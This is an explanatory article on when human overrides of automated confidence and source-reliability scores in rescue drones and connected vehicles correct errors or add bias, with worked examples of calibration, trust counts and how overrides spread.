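# Human override of automated reliability estimates: when it corrects errors and when it adds bias

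## What is an automated reliability estimate, and what does it mean to override one?

An automated reliability estimate is a number that a computer system attaches to an output, or to the source of an output, to indicate how far people can rely on it. Search drones, driving systems, and programs that read medical images all produce such numbers. A person overrides an estimate by adjusting the number, replacing it, or making a decision that goes against it. Designers allow overrides because a person at the scene may know something the system missed, although that person may also be mistaken.

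*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue drone that detects a possible victim with a confidence score of 0.43. It streams video to an operator, who can confirm the sighting, reject it or ask for more imagery. One reason for the low score in this example is that the detector's training images lacked snow. If the same drone sent the same score while flying over a collapsed building, a team leader on the ground might see a different reason for it, such as a concrete slab that hides all but a forearm and part of a shoulder from the camera. This is occlusion, which occurs when something in front of an object hides part or all of it from a sensor. Occlusion is a known weakness of such systems. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that colour detection from drones rarely finds a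 still or partly hidden person. The leader is fairly sure that someone is under the slab, and has to decide what to do about the 0.43.

### Three numbers that look alike

The 0.43 is a model confidence, the probability a model assigns to one prediction. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2021) describes an object detector's output as a list of detections, each with a category, a rectangular box and a confidence. The number therefore applies to this box in this image and does not measure how the drone performed yesterday.

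Source reliability is an estimate of how dependable a sensor, model or teammate has been over many reports. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) distinguish it from confidence in a single output, for headsets that overlay information on a rescuer's or soldier's view. Their estimate uses a running tally of evidence for and against a source and doesn't depend on any single output. A detection can therefore have a low confidence score, such as 0.43, even if the drone that sent it has an excellent record, or a high one, such as 0.95, if the drone's record is terrible.

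Both numbers are reliability estimates, though the field uses its terms loosely. Abraham and colleagues use "reliability" to mean whether a vision model suits its current environment. They propose estimating this from the model's uncertainty and from the mismatch between the scene and the training images. In their design, a drone with a detection threshold of 0.4 would normally start tracking the victim by itself at a detection score of 0.43, but it asks the operator first if snow has triggered a loss-of-reliability flag.

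A risk score, unlike a reliability estimate, estimates how likely some future event is. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 80 papers on people deciding with AI help, and its examples include the chance that police will rearrest a defendant within two years and the risk that a child reported to a hotline is being maltreated. In these cases the score is the system's output. A score of 0.43 for rearrest is a forecast about the defendant, and how reliable that forecast is remains a separate question.

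The distinction matters because researchers have mostly studied people overruling risk scores and recommendations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice and listed people's ability to change or contest that advice among the under-explored topics. A result about judges and risk scores may well hold for team leaders and confidence scores, but anyone applying it that way needs to explain why it should.

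### Calibrated on average, wrong in the rubble

Whether 0.43 deserves to be taken at face value depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predictions come true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

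P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value of p. This is a weaker property than it sounds. A model that marks every case 0.5 and is right half the time satisfies it perfectly, and is useless for telling one case from another.

Calibration also depends on how the cases are grouped. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this point. In the coarsest grouping, all cases form one group, and the model only has to get the overall average right. In the finest, every distinguishable case is its own group, and the model has to match the true probability for each one. Most practical checks fall between the two and group cases by confidence score. Perhaps nobody has checked calibration for people under rubble, the group the team leader cares about.

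Checking calibration by score alone can miss large differences between settings. In an invented example, a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.43, and 43 of them turn out to be people, so it looks perfectly calibrated at that score. But 80 of the detections came from open ground, where 27 were people, and 20 came from rubble, where 16 were people.

| Where the detection came from | Detections marked 0.43 | Actually people | Share |
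|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 80 | 27 | 34% |
| Rubble | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 43 | 43% |

A leader who knows only that this box lies in rubble would have good reason to read 0.43 as 0.8. But 0.43 could as easily be too high in rubble. If the site were full of coats and shop mannequins, for instance, raising the score would make it less accurate.

Real detectors' confidence scores can be more reliable in some cases than in others, and the size of this difference varies widely between detectors. Gilg and colleagues show that detections with the same confidence can have different success rates for small and large boxes. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested driving detectors and measured the average gap between confidence and actual correctness. For one detector, the gap rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, while for another family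 of detectors it stayed within 0.03 in all conditions. A team would therefore need to know how its own detector behaves before assuming that bad conditions make its confidence scores less reliable.

### Adjusting, replacing, deciding against

The leader's options differ mainly in how they affect other people and machines that may be using the same number. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes search drones with two confidence thresholds. Above the high one, the drone stops and alerts the operator. Between the two, it scans further around the object and sends an alert that expires, and it dismisses the detection if the extra scanning doesn't raise the confidence. If the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.6, a detection at 0.43 would lead the drone to scan the same slab again and probably dismiss it.

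Suppose first that the leader adjusts the number from 0.43 to 0.7. If the software treats the new value like a computed one, the value now crosses the upper threshold and the drone stays. The 0.7 combines what the camera picked up with what the leader saw, and a colleague looking at a screen elsewhere can't separate the two unless the display also shows the original number. A second person who notices the slab may then raise the number again, so that the same fact counts twice.

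Replacing the number goes further. If the leader types in 0.95, the figure contains nothing from the detector and is instead the leader's opinion in the format of a machine reading. That opinion may be what the rescue needs, but a medic who takes the 0.95 as independent confirmation of what the leader has just said over the radio is counting the same opinion twice.

The leader can also leave the 0.43 unchanged and send a crew to dig. The record then keeps the system's original estimate, which helps anyone who later checks the system's calibration. But other people can't tell from the number that the leader disagrees with it. The drone still follows its rule for 0.43, and a second team may skip the site because the screen shows a doubtful detection.

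Wilchek and colleagues allow the first two acts in their own system, PerceptiSync, where users can inspect incoming information and "adjust or replace the computed value". That value is the reliability of a source, so changing it affects how people treat whatever the source sends next, whereas changing a confidence score affects only one detection. A slab blocking the view of one body is a poor reason to lower a drone's reliability score. Wilchek and colleagues accept that overrides can introduce bias, but defend them because experts such as team leaders and dog handlers can correct for occlusion, blind spots and context that the model doesn't represent. They also report that in an earlier study of rescue teams, some teams used the scores as shared reference points in discussion, while others relied more on personal judgement. When a team discusses the scores, one person's correction soon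 spreads to the rest of the team.

European law distinguishes less finely between these acts. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's page, lets people who oversee high-risk AI systems "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

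The leader can override an estimate only if the system sends one. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested rescue detectors under simulated smoke, dust, rain and darkness, and they point out that a frame in which the detector missed a person looks the same as an empty one. Without a detection, no score like 0.43 appears on the screen to prompt a second look. The leader can still send a crew, but only if they notice the person unaided.

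### Two ways to fail, and how to count them

People can make two opposite errors with automated estimates. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, the leader sees the forearm but lets the drone move on because 0.43 is below the threshold. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when the system is more accurate than the person. A leader who dismisses a detection at 0.9 because the drone raised a false alarm that morning may be showing algorithm aversion. Identifying either tendency takes many decisions, because a sensible person will sometimes follow a system that turns out to be wrong and sometimes overrule one that turns out to be right.

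Counting requires three measures. The correction rate is the share of the system's errors that people override. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that people override. Override precision is the share of overrides in which the system was in fact wrong. Imagine a detector that gives 100 yes-or-no answers, of which 80 are right, and a leader who overrides 22 of them:

| | System wrong | System right |
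|---|---|---|
| Leader overrides | 12 | 10 |
| Leader lets it stand | 8 | 70 |

The correction rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false override rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Override precision is 12 out of 22, about 55%. The leader fixed 12 answers and spoiled 10, so 82 are right instead of 80.

Suppose the same leader now has a better detector, one that is right 95 times in 100, while the correction rate and the false override rate stay the same. The leader fixes 3 errors and spoils about 12 correct answers. Precision falls to roughly 20%, and the number of correct answers drops from 95 to about 86. The leader is as good at spotting errors as before, but there are fewer to correct. A study that reports only how many errors people caught would miss this drop.

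Raees and Papangelis found no agreed set of metrics in the experiments they reviewed, but two of the measures in use correspond to the ones above. Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) is the complement of the correction rate, and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) is the same as the false override rate. Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so the harm from needless overrides has had less attention. Twenty studies had people commit to an answer before seeing the system's, which lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds from those who agreed with the system all along. Researchers can't make that distinction for a leader whose screen shows 0.43 from the start, because the leader never records a first answer.

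When the overridden estimate is a probability, such as a confidence of 0.43, it isn't right or wrong in a single case, so the three measures apply only once a threshold has turned it into a yes or a no. To score the probability itself, one can take its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 if a person is there and 0 if not. Raising 0.43 to 0.8 cuts that penalty from about 0.32 to 0.04 if someone is under the slab, and increases it from about 0.18 to 0.64 if nobody is. Averaging the change in penalty over many adjustments shows whether the leader's changes help.

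### Truth now, truth later

Judging whether something under a collapsed building is a person is a perceptual task. The answer already exists, and the leader at the site will find out fairly soon because somebody can lift the slab. Judging whether a child will be harmed is a predictive task, since the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet.

Lai and colleagues make a closely related distinction based on where the correct answers come from. In what they call emulation tasks, such as deciding whether an image includes people, human judgement supplies the answers and the machine imitates it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) adds that human performance is 100% by definition when people define the truth. In discovery tasks, such as predicting rearrest, the answers come from social or biological processes outside anyone's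 judgement. People often do badly at these tasks, and in some lie-detection tasks they were close to guessing. A rescue doesn't fit either category perfectly, because whether a body is under the slab doesn't depend on what an annotator thinks. Lai and colleagues count finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan as discovery, although it looks like a perceptual task, because the doctor reading the image has no direct access to the answer.

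Overrides will probably work better in perceptual tasks, because the person may have a better view than the camera and quick feedback gives them a chance to learn when their corrections are worth making. A hotline worker who overrides a risk score may wait months for an outcome, and if the worker's decision protects the child, the predicted harm never occurs and the score looks wrong. Delayed feedback can also lead people to the wrong conclusions. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports an experiment with several AI agents in which participants often blamed the wrong agent for a failure and then revised decisions that had little to do with it.

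## How does an override change the number that the system acts on?

When someone overrides a reliability estimate, the software usually keeps recalculating it as new reports come in. How long the override lasts depends on how the software computes the estimate, and its effects can spread to anything else that uses the estimate. Source reliability is the clearest example, because several systems compute it from a running count of how a source's past reports turned out.

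### Counting reports for and against a source

*Towards Trustworthy Perception Information Sharing on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies one such count, the Dirichlet-categorical trust model, to cars that share what their cameras detect. (This is a different group from the Guo and colleagues who studied calibration.) Engineers use "trust" to mean source reliability. The model sorts each report into one of a fixed set of categories and uses the counts so far to estimate how often each category comes up, expressing that estimate as a Dirichlet distribution.

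One car sends another a list of objects, each with a position and a type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist). Where the two cars' views overlap, the receiving car's software compares the list with the output of its own detector. An object that matches counts as positive evidence about the sender, and one with the wrong position or type counts as negative. If an object is outside the receiver's view or too far away for its detector, the software can't check it and counts it as uncertain. If a message lists ten objects and the receiver confirms eight and contradicts one, the software adds 8 to the positive count, 1 to the negative count and 1 to the uncertain count. Later messages add to the same totals.

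Wilchek and colleagues, who build on this model, give the resulting estimate as

reliability = α / (α + β + γ)

where α, β and γ are the amounts of positive, negative and uncertain evidence. Counts of 8, 1 and 1 give 8/10, or 0.80.

The counts record agreement with the receiver, which can itself be wrong. If the receiving car's detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, a correct report counts against the sender. Uncertain reports also lower the estimate as much as negative ones, since both appear only in the denominator. A drone with 8 confirmed reports, 1 contradicted report and 11 that nobody could check would score 8/20, or 0.40. It may have been flying where there was no other camera, which is where a rescue team needs it most. An operator who knows this has a good reason to raise the estimate.

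Software can handle part of this problem by itself. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system for city intersections that uses laser-scanner data to work out which areas each sensor can see at a given moment. If an object is hidden from a sensor, the sensor's failure to report it does not count against either the sensor or the object. Wilchek and colleagues give occlusion as one reason for letting people override scores, so a system with this feature would presumably need fewer overrides for occlusion.

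The model as Guo and colleagues present it also has a separate constant for impressions formed without solid evidence, such as "prejudice, preference and general opinion obtained from hearsay". For a car that always distrusts vehicles from one manufacturer, the constant would be below 0.5. The ratio above has no such constant, so an operator's opinion has to enter the calculation some other way.

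Guo and colleagues tested a way to reduce the number of uncertain reports by sharpening images of distant objects. Sharpening raised a classifier's accuracy on distant vehicles from about 46% to 62%, but the benefit for detecting them in full street scenes was unstable. They didn't report a test of whether the trust scores identify good sources.

### Settings, prompts and replacement values in PerceptiSync

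*PerceptiSync* (Wilchek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined the Dirichlet-categorical model with four user configurations for networks of connected cars, drone swarms or security cameras. In their 2026 paper on headsets, Wilchek and colleagues extended this into what they call human-centered system reliability, an estimate that depends on both the evidence and the user's preferences.

A team's preferences control how fast a source's score changes. The trust level determines how cautiously the system takes in new information. Another setting determines whether a source must have a history before its score can change. A third sets how many reliable observations in a row the system needs before it adjusts its trust in a source. Wilchek and colleagues suggest that a team might choose a more cautious trust level in poor visibility, or when it has just started using a new kind of sensor.

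These settings let a person influence the estimate without overriding it. Two operators who receive identical reports from the same drone can get different scores for it if one chose cautious settings and the other permissive ones. Someone comparing the scores would need to know the settings to tell whether the operators disagree about the drone or only about how quickly to trust drones in general.

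The system can prompt a person for a judgement when sources conflict, when a detection is uncertain or when nothing corroborates it. Agreement between sources reduces the need for intervention. If an optional monitoring feature is on, users see their own scene, the information from the sending source and the computed reliability before they adjust or replace that value. Wilchek and colleagues concede that changing the value "can introduce bias". To support letting experts do it, they cite De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which concerned a risk score rather than the reliability of a source.

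The prompts also affect which errors people get a chance to correct. If two drones make the same mistake because their detectors were trained on similar images, their reports agree and their scores rise. The system is then less likely to prompt an operator, and without a prompt the operator would have to notice the error unaided.

### What happens to the counts

Suppose a drone has 8 positive reports, 1 negative and 1 uncertain, which give it a reliability of 0.80. The operator sees dust from a collapsing wall settle on the drone's lens and replaces the 0.80 with 0.30. A ground crew then confirms one more of the drone's detections. The reliability displayed next depends on how the software handled the 0.30.

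If the software changed only the displayed value, the new report brings the counts to 9, 1 and 1. The software then recalculates the ratio as 9/11, or 0.82, which erases the override. An operator who is busy with something else may still assume that the system rates the drone as unreliable.

The software could instead rewrite the counts to fit the operator's number, for instance as 3, 6 and 1. One more positive report then gives 4/11, or 0.36, so the estimate stays close to the operator's number. But the record now omits five confirmed detections and includes five failures that never happened, so nobody who checks the drone's performance later can recover the true figures from the counts.

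A designer who wants to keep the real reports can treat the operator's view as additional evidence. If that view counts as five negative reports, the totals become 8, 6 and 1 and the reliability is 8/15, or 0.53, well above the 0.30 the operator asked for. It would have to count as 17 negative reports to bring the reliability down to about 0.30, and the drone would then need 68 positive reports in a row to return to 0.80.

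| What the software does | Counts after the override | Value at once | After one more positive report | Positive reports needed to reach 0.80 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the display | 8, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Rewrites the counts | 3, 6, 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 25 |
| Adds 5 negative reports | 8, 6, 1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Adds 17 negative reports | 8, 18, 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 68 |

The best treatment depends on whether the problem with the lens is temporary or permanent. If the lens is dusty and someone wipes it ten minutes later, a drone that needs 25 good reports to recover will still carry a penalty for a fault it no longer has. If the lens is permanently scratched, changing only the display is the worst choice, because a single lucky detection cancels a correct warning. The operator probably knows whether the problem is temporary, but a single number such as 0.30 can't record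 that.

An override changes the value less when the drone has a longer record. With 80 positive reports, 10 negative and 10 uncertain, the starting value is again 0.80, but five extra negative reports lower it only to 0.76. That seems fair if the operator has only a general doubt about the drone, since a hundred reports should count for more than a hunch. But the drop is too small if dust has just landed on the lens, because the hundred reports came from a clean lens and are a poor guide to what the drone will send next.

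Wilchek and colleagues (2026) don't specify what PerceptiSync does to the counts when a user replaces a value. They describe the framework as integrating "real-time human feedback into trust updates", which suggests that an override has a more lasting effect than a changed display but fits either of the other treatments. A team that wanted to use such a system would have to find out, because the effect of typing 0.30 could range from a momentary change to a lasting penalty.

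User settings could complicate this further. Suppose an override changes only the displayed score, and the software waits for three reliable reports in a row before updating a score. The screen would show 0.30 through the first two reliable reports, then jump to 11/13, or about 0.85, on the third. To the operator, the override would seem to have worked and then failed for no reason.

Hallyburton and Pajic's system stores an opinion more flexibly, using only positive and negative evidence. It can change the average while keeping the total amount of evidence fixed, or change the total while keeping the average. They use this to make a sensor's score less certain when no new measurements arrive. An override could use the same arithmetic, with operators giving their number more weight when they are more confident. If an unsure operator entered 0.30 with the weight of three reports instead of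 ten, one positive report would then raise it to 0.48.

The weight a system gives to negative evidence also affects how hard an override is to undo. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) simulates travellers who learn whether to believe route guidance. For those who rely on an app, a failure has five times the weight of a success, an illustrative ratio not taken from field data. Ignoring the model's gradual discounting of old evidence, a source at 0.80 would need 20 successes to make up for one failure. If software with that rule recorded an operator's mistaken doubt as a failure, the source would need the same 20 successes to recover. *IPEK* (2026), a scheme for scoring vehicles that report road events, instead restrains the effect of a single negative report with a 50% limit called "trust inertia". A similar limit on overrides would reduce the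 harm from mistaken doubt about a good source, but it would equally weaken a correct warning about a bad one.

### How a changed number spreads

Guo and colleagues propose weighting each source by its trust value when a car combines data from several sources. Overriding a source's trust value therefore changes the conclusions about every object it reports. Suppose the dusty drone detects a possible person under a slab with a confidence of 0.43, a robot on the ground gives the same spot 0.20, and the software averages the two values, weighted by reliability. With the drone's reliability at 0.80 and the robot's at 0.60, the combined value is 0.33. If the operator lowers the drone's reliability to 0.30, the combined value falls to 0.28. If the software dismisses anything below 0.3, the override ends the search of that spot, even though the operator was thinking about the lens and may never have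 looked at the slab.

The size of an override's effect depends on a setting that the operator may not know about. Hallyburton and Pajic's software keeps a running estimate of each object's position and shifts it towards every new measurement. It multiplies the shift by the sensor's trust value, raised to a power that the designer chooses. With a power of 1, lowering trust from 0.80 to 0.30 cuts the shift from 80% of its full size to 30%. With a power of 2, the same change cuts it from 64% to 9%, which comes close to ignoring the sensor. In simulated attacks, the system identified compromised sensors with nearly 90% accuracy, so this weighting can be useful when the trust values are good. The trust values in those tests came from sensor data, with no human overrides.

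Guo and colleagues also suggest a threshold below which a car would ignore everything a source sends. If the threshold is 0.5, an operator who lowers a drone's reliability estimate from 0.55 to 0.45 removes all its detections from the shared picture, including correct ones. A small adjustment that crosses the threshold can therefore have a larger effect than a big one that doesn't.

A threshold can also make a mistaken override permanent. If the software discards a distrusted source's reports without checking them, it can never collect the positive evidence that would raise the source's score. *CATS* (2025), a framework for self-driving cars that share sensor data, avoids this. A car's software leaves data from untrusted senders out of its perception but keeps verifying it, so a sender can rebuild its reputation. An override that sets a score too high can also go uncorrected in a system like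 PerceptiSync, where higher reliability can mean fewer prompts, because nobody may be asked to check the source again.

Lowering one source's score can change the scores of others. In Hallyburton and Pajic's design, each sensor and each tracked object has a trust value, and each kind of value affects the other. A sensor that reports an object adds positive evidence for it, and a sensor that should have reported the object but didn't adds negative evidence, both in proportion to the sensor's trust value. Suppose the drone, at 0.80, reports a person, and the ground robot, at 0.60, has a clear view of the spot and reports nothing. Starting from one unit of evidence on each side, the person's trust value is 1.8/3.4, or 0.53. If an override lowers the drone to 0.30, the person's value is 1.3/2.9, or 0.45. The software then rates the robot's failure to report the person at 1 minus the person's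 trust value, so the override raises that rating from 0.47 to 0.55. If a person really is there, the override has lowered the drone's trust value even though the drone was right, and improved the robot's rating even though the robot was wrong.

Machines can also pass scores to others that have never dealt with the source. In Guo and colleagues' method, a car that trusts a second car can use that car's experience to derive an indirect trust value for a third. When several cars offer recommendations, the software pools their evidence. This works well if each car has observed the source separately. But suppose two drones received the operator's rewritten counts of 3, 6 and 1, and each pass them to a newly arrived robot. The robot's software adds them up to 6, 12 and 2. The displayed reliability is still 0.30, but the operator's opinion has become twice as hard to overturn, because the dusty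 drone now needs 50 positive reports instead of 25 to get back to 0.80. Hallyburton and Pajic note that engineers call this kind of double counting a rumour.

The effect of an override also depends on where it enters the network. In *CATS*, vehicles assess one another and send the results to a central authority, which signs updated trust information and distributes it to all of them. If a designer added human overrides to such a system, an override entered on a single vehicle would be one assessment among many, and the others could outweigh it. If a supervisor changed the score at the central authority, every vehicle would filter its data by that person's judgement. The signature would confirm where the update came from, but not whether the judgement was sound.

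People who never saw the scene receive the number with even less detail. For headsets, Wilchek and colleagues suggest signals that a rescuer can read at a glance, such as a border around the display that changes colour with the reliability of incoming information. A handler on the far side of the building might see the border change from the "trusting" colour to the "cautious" one and start to discount the drone, but nothing on the display would show that the cause was dust that someone has since wiped off.

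### What the evaluations measured

Wilchek and colleagues evaluated PerceptiSync in two stages. They followed its performance over time on a benchmark computer-vision dataset, then added the user configurations to test how accurate its trust values were and how it handled false positives. They report a mean Kendall's tau of 0.228, compared with 0.051 for trust frameworks that use AI alone.

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed orderings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.228 means the orderings agree on about 61% of pairs, and 0.051 means they agree on about 53%. PerceptiSync did better than the AI-only frameworks, but the agreement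 is still weak.

Tau is also a poor measure of whether a particular override was accurate, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If three drones score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, lowering the middle score to 0.30 leaves the order unchanged, so tau would be the same whether that drone's true reliability was 0.30 or 0.80. And because the comparison is between whole frameworks, it can't separate the benefit of letting people replace values from the benefit of the other settings.

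Wilchek and colleagues also studied how rescue professionals work with such scores, using a method they named the Council of Wizards. It extends the Wizard-of-Oz technique, in which a hidden person simulates a computer system so that researchers can study how people use it before it exists. In the Council version, several hidden operators each simulate a different vision system and its trust scores. The simulated sources included a headset, a camera on a search dog's harness and a drone.

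OwnYourAI's summary of *The Influence of Distributed AI in Trust and Collaboration for Search-and-Rescue Teams* describes 24 experts who watched search-and-rescue footage in small teams and made group decisions with or without a simulated AI. Teams with the AI took 55.5 seconds on average to reach consensus, compared with 134.3 seconds for teams without it. Some participants found the AI's detections distracting, or struggled when the detections conflicted. Faster agreement helps a rescue only if the teams agree on the right thing, which decision times don't measure. The sample was also small, with at most 12 teams.

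The participants chose their own trust settings beforehand. Wilchek and colleagues report that moderate or trusting settings went with higher average trust scores and faster decisions than cautious settings did. The higher scores are unsurprising because the settings help to determine them. The moderate or trusting settings may also have saved time, or people who decide quickly may prefer them. Only an experiment that assigned the settings at random could distinguish these two explanations for the faster decisions.

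The 2026 paper by Wilchek and colleagues gives no figure for whether the values people typed in were more accurate than the ones they replaced, and neither the tau result nor the decision times show this. To measure it, researchers would have to keep both values and compare them with the source's later performance. For example, if 7 of the dusty drone's next 20 detections were real, a rate of 0.35, the operator's 0.30 was much closer than the computed 0.80.

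## What can a person at the scene know that the system does not?

An override can improve an estimate only if the person has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system did not use. The operator who lowered the dusty drone's score knew about the lens, which the count of past reports did not cover. Other people at a scene may know what lies behind an obstacle, what the neighbours said, or that the picture on the screen is ten minutes old. They may also be wrong, or know only what the system has already used.

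### Why confidence can stay high when something blocks the view

A detector computes its confidence from the pixels in an image. Suppose a drone photographs a concrete slab twice, once with a person trapped completely underneath and once with nobody there. If the two images are identical, the detector gives them the same score, however well its designers trained it. At best, that score matches the share of such images in which someone is under the slab. A rescuer who hears knocking under the slab has evidence that training on images cannot supply.

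Hiding part of a person changes the image, so a detector's confidence score might fall as more of the body disappears. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (Yuanzhi He, 2026) tested this idea with simulated food items on a table. The study used Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a user describes in words. It searched a robot's camera images for one item, such as a soup can, with between 3 and 12 other items in front of it. The simulator counted exactly how many of the target's pixels the camera could see, and the study classed the target as visible if there were at least 40.

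| Items in front of the target | Scenes with the target visible | Mean confidence | Scenes in which the detector reported the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.39 | 97% |
| 9 | 67% | 0.39 | 95% |
| 12 | 12% | 0.40 | 92% |

Grounding DINO's confidence stayed level because it was detecting similar items nearby. Even in the easiest scenes, only 29% of its confident boxes matched the target. Two other detectors, OWLv2 and SAM 3, did much better in those scenes, and their confidence fell as the target disappeared from view. But with 12 items in front of the target, none of the three detectors' confident detections matched it.

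Similarly, a person detector at a collapsed building might, with high confidence, draw a box around a rescuer standing in front of the slab. The picture does contain a person, but the score is unrelated to the victim. A team leader who can see the box would spot the mistake at once, but one who receives only "person, 0.9" could not.

A score can also be low when nothing is blocking the view. When the food items stood in a ring around the target, the target stayed visible to the camera in almost every scene, but Grounding DINO's detection rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the ring filled up. Before raising a low score because of occlusion, a leader should check that something is blocking the view.

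In the study's 40 real video clips, Grounding DINO's average confidence fell from 0.73 when the object was fully visible to 0.53 when less than about a third of its usual area showed. This was a more sensible response than in the simulation, but the detector still reported the object in 99% of the 138 heavily hidden frames, and 94% of the boxes it drew in them were in the wrong place. Those frames came from only nine clips, so the exact percentages could easily differ in other footage.

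Moving the camera solved most of the problem. In the scenes with 12 items in front of the target, the best of 24 viewpoints always showed it, a gain of 88 percentage points over the fixed camera. An estimate based on Grounding DINO's confidence would have put the gain at 8 points. A drone that takes a second look only when its confidence is low would rarely have moved in these scenes, but a rescuer who distrusts the angle can walk round the slab.

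### Darkness, weather and height

Detectors also fail in conditions that their training images didn't cover. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* trained its driving detectors only on clear daytime scenes. The results at night show that a small calibration error (the gap between confidence and correctness) can reveal little.

| Detector | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, night | Pedestrians found, clear | Pedestrians found, night |
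|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.01 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.58 | 55% | 31% |

YOLO11m's calibration was slightly better at night, even though it missed almost two thirds of the pedestrians. Calibration error covers only the detections a system makes, so missed pedestrians don't affect it. An operator could mostly trust the scores on the screen and still not know how many pedestrians the detector had missed. The night images came from a different dataset than the clear ones, so darkness may not explain the whole drop in detection.

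Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided that problem by artificially darkening the same rescue images to about a twenty-second of their original light level, which they compare to a dim dusk. Three detectors found none of the 1,434 people in two sets of darkened test images. Lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped, because the detectors made almost no correct detections at any threshold. On 300 real night images from drones, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Extra training on darkened images raised its success on the artificially darkened images from zero to 19%, but it still found only 4 people in the real night images.

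A person who knows that the detector works badly in the dark can correct for missed victims without seeing them, just by noticing that the sun has gone down. A missed victim has no score to raise, so the useful override is to treat the area as unsearched.

However, an operator can't always tell how well a detector is working from how the image looks. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced image contrast almost equally, but in one set of images YOLOv11 found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust. An operator who judged by how washed-out the images looked would have trusted the detector about equally in both. In heavy simulated rain, it found 86% of people, almost as many as the 89% it found in clear images.

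Bad conditions can also produce detections of people who aren't there. Simulated sunlight glinting off water raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655. Someone on the bank who can see the glare has good reason to lower the scores of detections on the water.

There is less evidence on how height affects calibration. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), recent detectors for infrared images taken from 60 to 130 metres have become better at finding tiny people, but their developers did not evaluate whether the confidence scores were reliable. Getting closer doesn't always raise the score. In a forest test in *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026), a drone's confidence was 0.72 at one metre from the target, where its estimate of the target's position was off by 0.95 metres, and 0.85 at three metres. In a city scene, confidence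 fell with distance, from at least 0.86 within three metres to 0.76 at seven. These are raw scores for a handful of distances and don't show how often the detector was right.

Some blind spots come from the sensor's position. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey of systems that move their own cameras, lists forest canopy, damaged buildings, smoke and poor light as things that can hide the ground from a camera pointing straight down. A handler who walks under the trees can see ground that the drone cannot, but only within a few metres.

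### Context, old data and broken inputs

A person at the scene can learn relevant facts that were never given to the system. A neighbour may tell the team leader that the family was away on holiday, or that the grandmother always slept in the room now under the slab, and the drone's image would look the same in both cases.

Operators can use such knowledge when they set up the search. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, the operator chooses the drones' height, speed and two confidence thresholds, based partly on the type of area and existing intelligence. Lowering a threshold where a witness last saw the missing person would show the operator weaker detections without changing their scores. But the lower threshold would also apply to scarecrows and tree stumps in that area, so the operator could see more false detections.

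A person at the scene may also know better than the system where a detection is. *Active Visual Perception* points out that a correct detection can still be hard to match to a place on the ground if the drone's positioning is unreliable. The software may report 90% confidence that there is a person in the image while its map shows them in the wrong courtyard. A rescuer who recognises the broken staircase in the picture can correct the map, but has no reason to change the 90% estimate.

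A score can also be out of date. If a drone scanned a courtyard ten minutes ago, the person it found may have walked away. Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, handle this in simulated rescues by giving each square of a robot's map a confidence value, *c*, which stands for how good and how fresh the information is. When the robot sees the square again, the value becomes

c + η(1 − c)

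where η is the quality of the scan, between 0 and 1. While the square is out of sight, the value drops by a fixed amount at every step. With a scan quality of 0.8 and a drop of 0.05 per step, a first scan takes the confidence from 0 to 0.80, four steps without a view bring it down to 0.60, and a second scan lifts it to 0.92. The stored observation stays as it was, so the map still shows a person in the square, only with less confidence.

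That rule assumes all squares go out of date at the same rate. If a wall falls into the courtyard one minute after the scan, the software still subtracts 0.05 at a time. Someone who saw the wall fall knows the old observation is worthless.

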